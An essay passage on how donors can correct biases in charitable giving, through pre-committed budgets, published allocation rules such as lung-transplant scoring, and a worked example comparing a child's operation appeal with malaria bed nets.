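Comparing charities isn't always enough to correct the distortion. Caviola and Greene cite research in which people were willing to choose the better of two cancer charities but much less willing to move their money from cancer to malaria. Comparison can also draw attention to the wrong thing. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* found that donors who see several appeals together favour those farther from their fundraising goals. A charity may be far from its goal because it badly needs money, or only because it set an ambitious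 target.

A donor can also decide how much to give before seeing any particular case. Thinking harder about where the money should go then can't reduce the total, as it might after a lesson about bias. The direct evidence covers how much people give rather than which victims they choose to help. In *The impact of timing and type of donation decision on charitable giving* (Chugunova, Nicklisch and Schnapp, 2025), people decided on a donation either before or after earning money in an online task. The timing made no difference, but more people gave, and they gave more, when they pledged a share of their future income instead of a fixed sum.

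Some people make this a lasting commitment. About 20,000 donors and pledgers record more than $80 million in donations a year with Giving What We Can, an organisation best known for its pledge to give away 10 per cent of income. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* estimates that every dollar the organisation spent that year caused $7 of donations to highly effective charities. The organisation is judging its own work, and people who sign such a pledge were probably generous already, so it is hard to know how much of their giving the pledge caused.

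Within the budget, a donor can set aside a separate sum for personal causes, so that a friend's sponsored run competes with other personal causes and not with malaria nets. The bundling experiments support this indirectly, because they suggest that many donors will give part of their money based on effectiveness if they can give the rest as they please. They also suggest that most people would want to reserve at least half for their favourites, which is more than an impartial adviser would recommend. A donor who decides the split at the start of the year, before anyone has asked for money, may reserve less.

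Institutions can do something similar by publishing the rules that decide who gets help, as NICE does with its cost limits and weights for severity. The students who moved Sheri up the waiting list were allowed to ignore its order. A charity could bar anyone who had just heard from one of the children from changing the order.

Lung transplants in the United States show what rules for choosing whom to help can do. Until 2005, patients mostly got lungs in order of their time on the waiting list. A score based on urgency and expected benefit then replaced waiting time for patients aged 12 and over, and fewer people died waiting in the first years afterwards. The score may have helped, but other aspects of care were changing too.

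In 2013 the parents of Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old with cystic fibrosis, objected to a rule that put children under 12 behind older patients for adult lungs. After a national campaign, a federal judge ordered the government to suspend the rule for her, and she received a transplant within days. Someone else on the list, whose name the public never learned, may have waited longer as a result. But the campaign also exposed a possible unfairness to young children, and the transplant network let hospitals apply for exceptions for others like her. A good system needs a way to review such complaints and, when they are sound, to change the rule for everyone in the same position.

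### Where to give $1,000

Suppose Ruth earns $50,000 a year and decides each January to give away 2 per cent of it. She reserves $200 of the $1,000 for personal causes and plans to give the other $800 wherever it will do the most good. In March, a colleague sends her an appeal for Leo, a six-year-old in her town who needs $50,000 for an operation abroad. Ruth knows his school, and her first impulse is to send the whole $1,000.

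Ruth begins by finding out what the money would do. Online medical appeals are often too optimistic. *The ethics of crowdfunding in paediatric neurology* reports that 20 of 171 pages found in a search wrongly called a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, a "cure". It also cites a study in which 408 medical appeals together raised only about a fifth of their targets. Ruth therefore asks whether Leo's own doctors recommend the operation, whether insurance might pay, and what will happen to the money if the appeal falls short.

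Suppose she learns that the operation would raise Leo's chance of survival by 25 percentage points. The cost per death averted is then $50,000 divided by 0.25, or $200,000. The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, put its own figure at $5,500 in 2021. If each dollar for Leo counts as an equal part of the operation, Ruth's choices look like this:

| To Leo | To bed nets | Expected deaths averted |
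|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0 | 0.005 |
| $500 | $500 | 0.093 |
| $200 | $800 | 0.146 |
| $0 | $1,000 | 0.182 |

An equal split, the option that Caviola and Greene offered, does nearly 19 times as much good as giving everything to Leo, and about half as much as giving everything to nets. Ruth's original plan of $200 for Leo and $800 for nets achieves about 80 per cent of the maximum. If she gives Leo everything, she loses roughly a one in seven chance of saving somebody else's life (about 0.14 deaths averted). She may still choose Leo, particularly if he is her nephew, but she will know how much good she is giving up.

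The nets won't always be clearly better. If Leo needed a $2,000 operation with the same benefit, the cost per death averted would be $8,000, close enough to the figure for the nets that she might reasonably ignore the difference. If the appeal for the $50,000 operation were exactly $1,000 short on its last day and nobody else would give, her $1,000 would provide the whole 25-point increase in his chance of survival, or 0.25 expected deaths averted, which is more than the nets would avert. But a popular appeal that close to its target will probably find another donor, in which case her $1,000 would add almost nothing to his chances.
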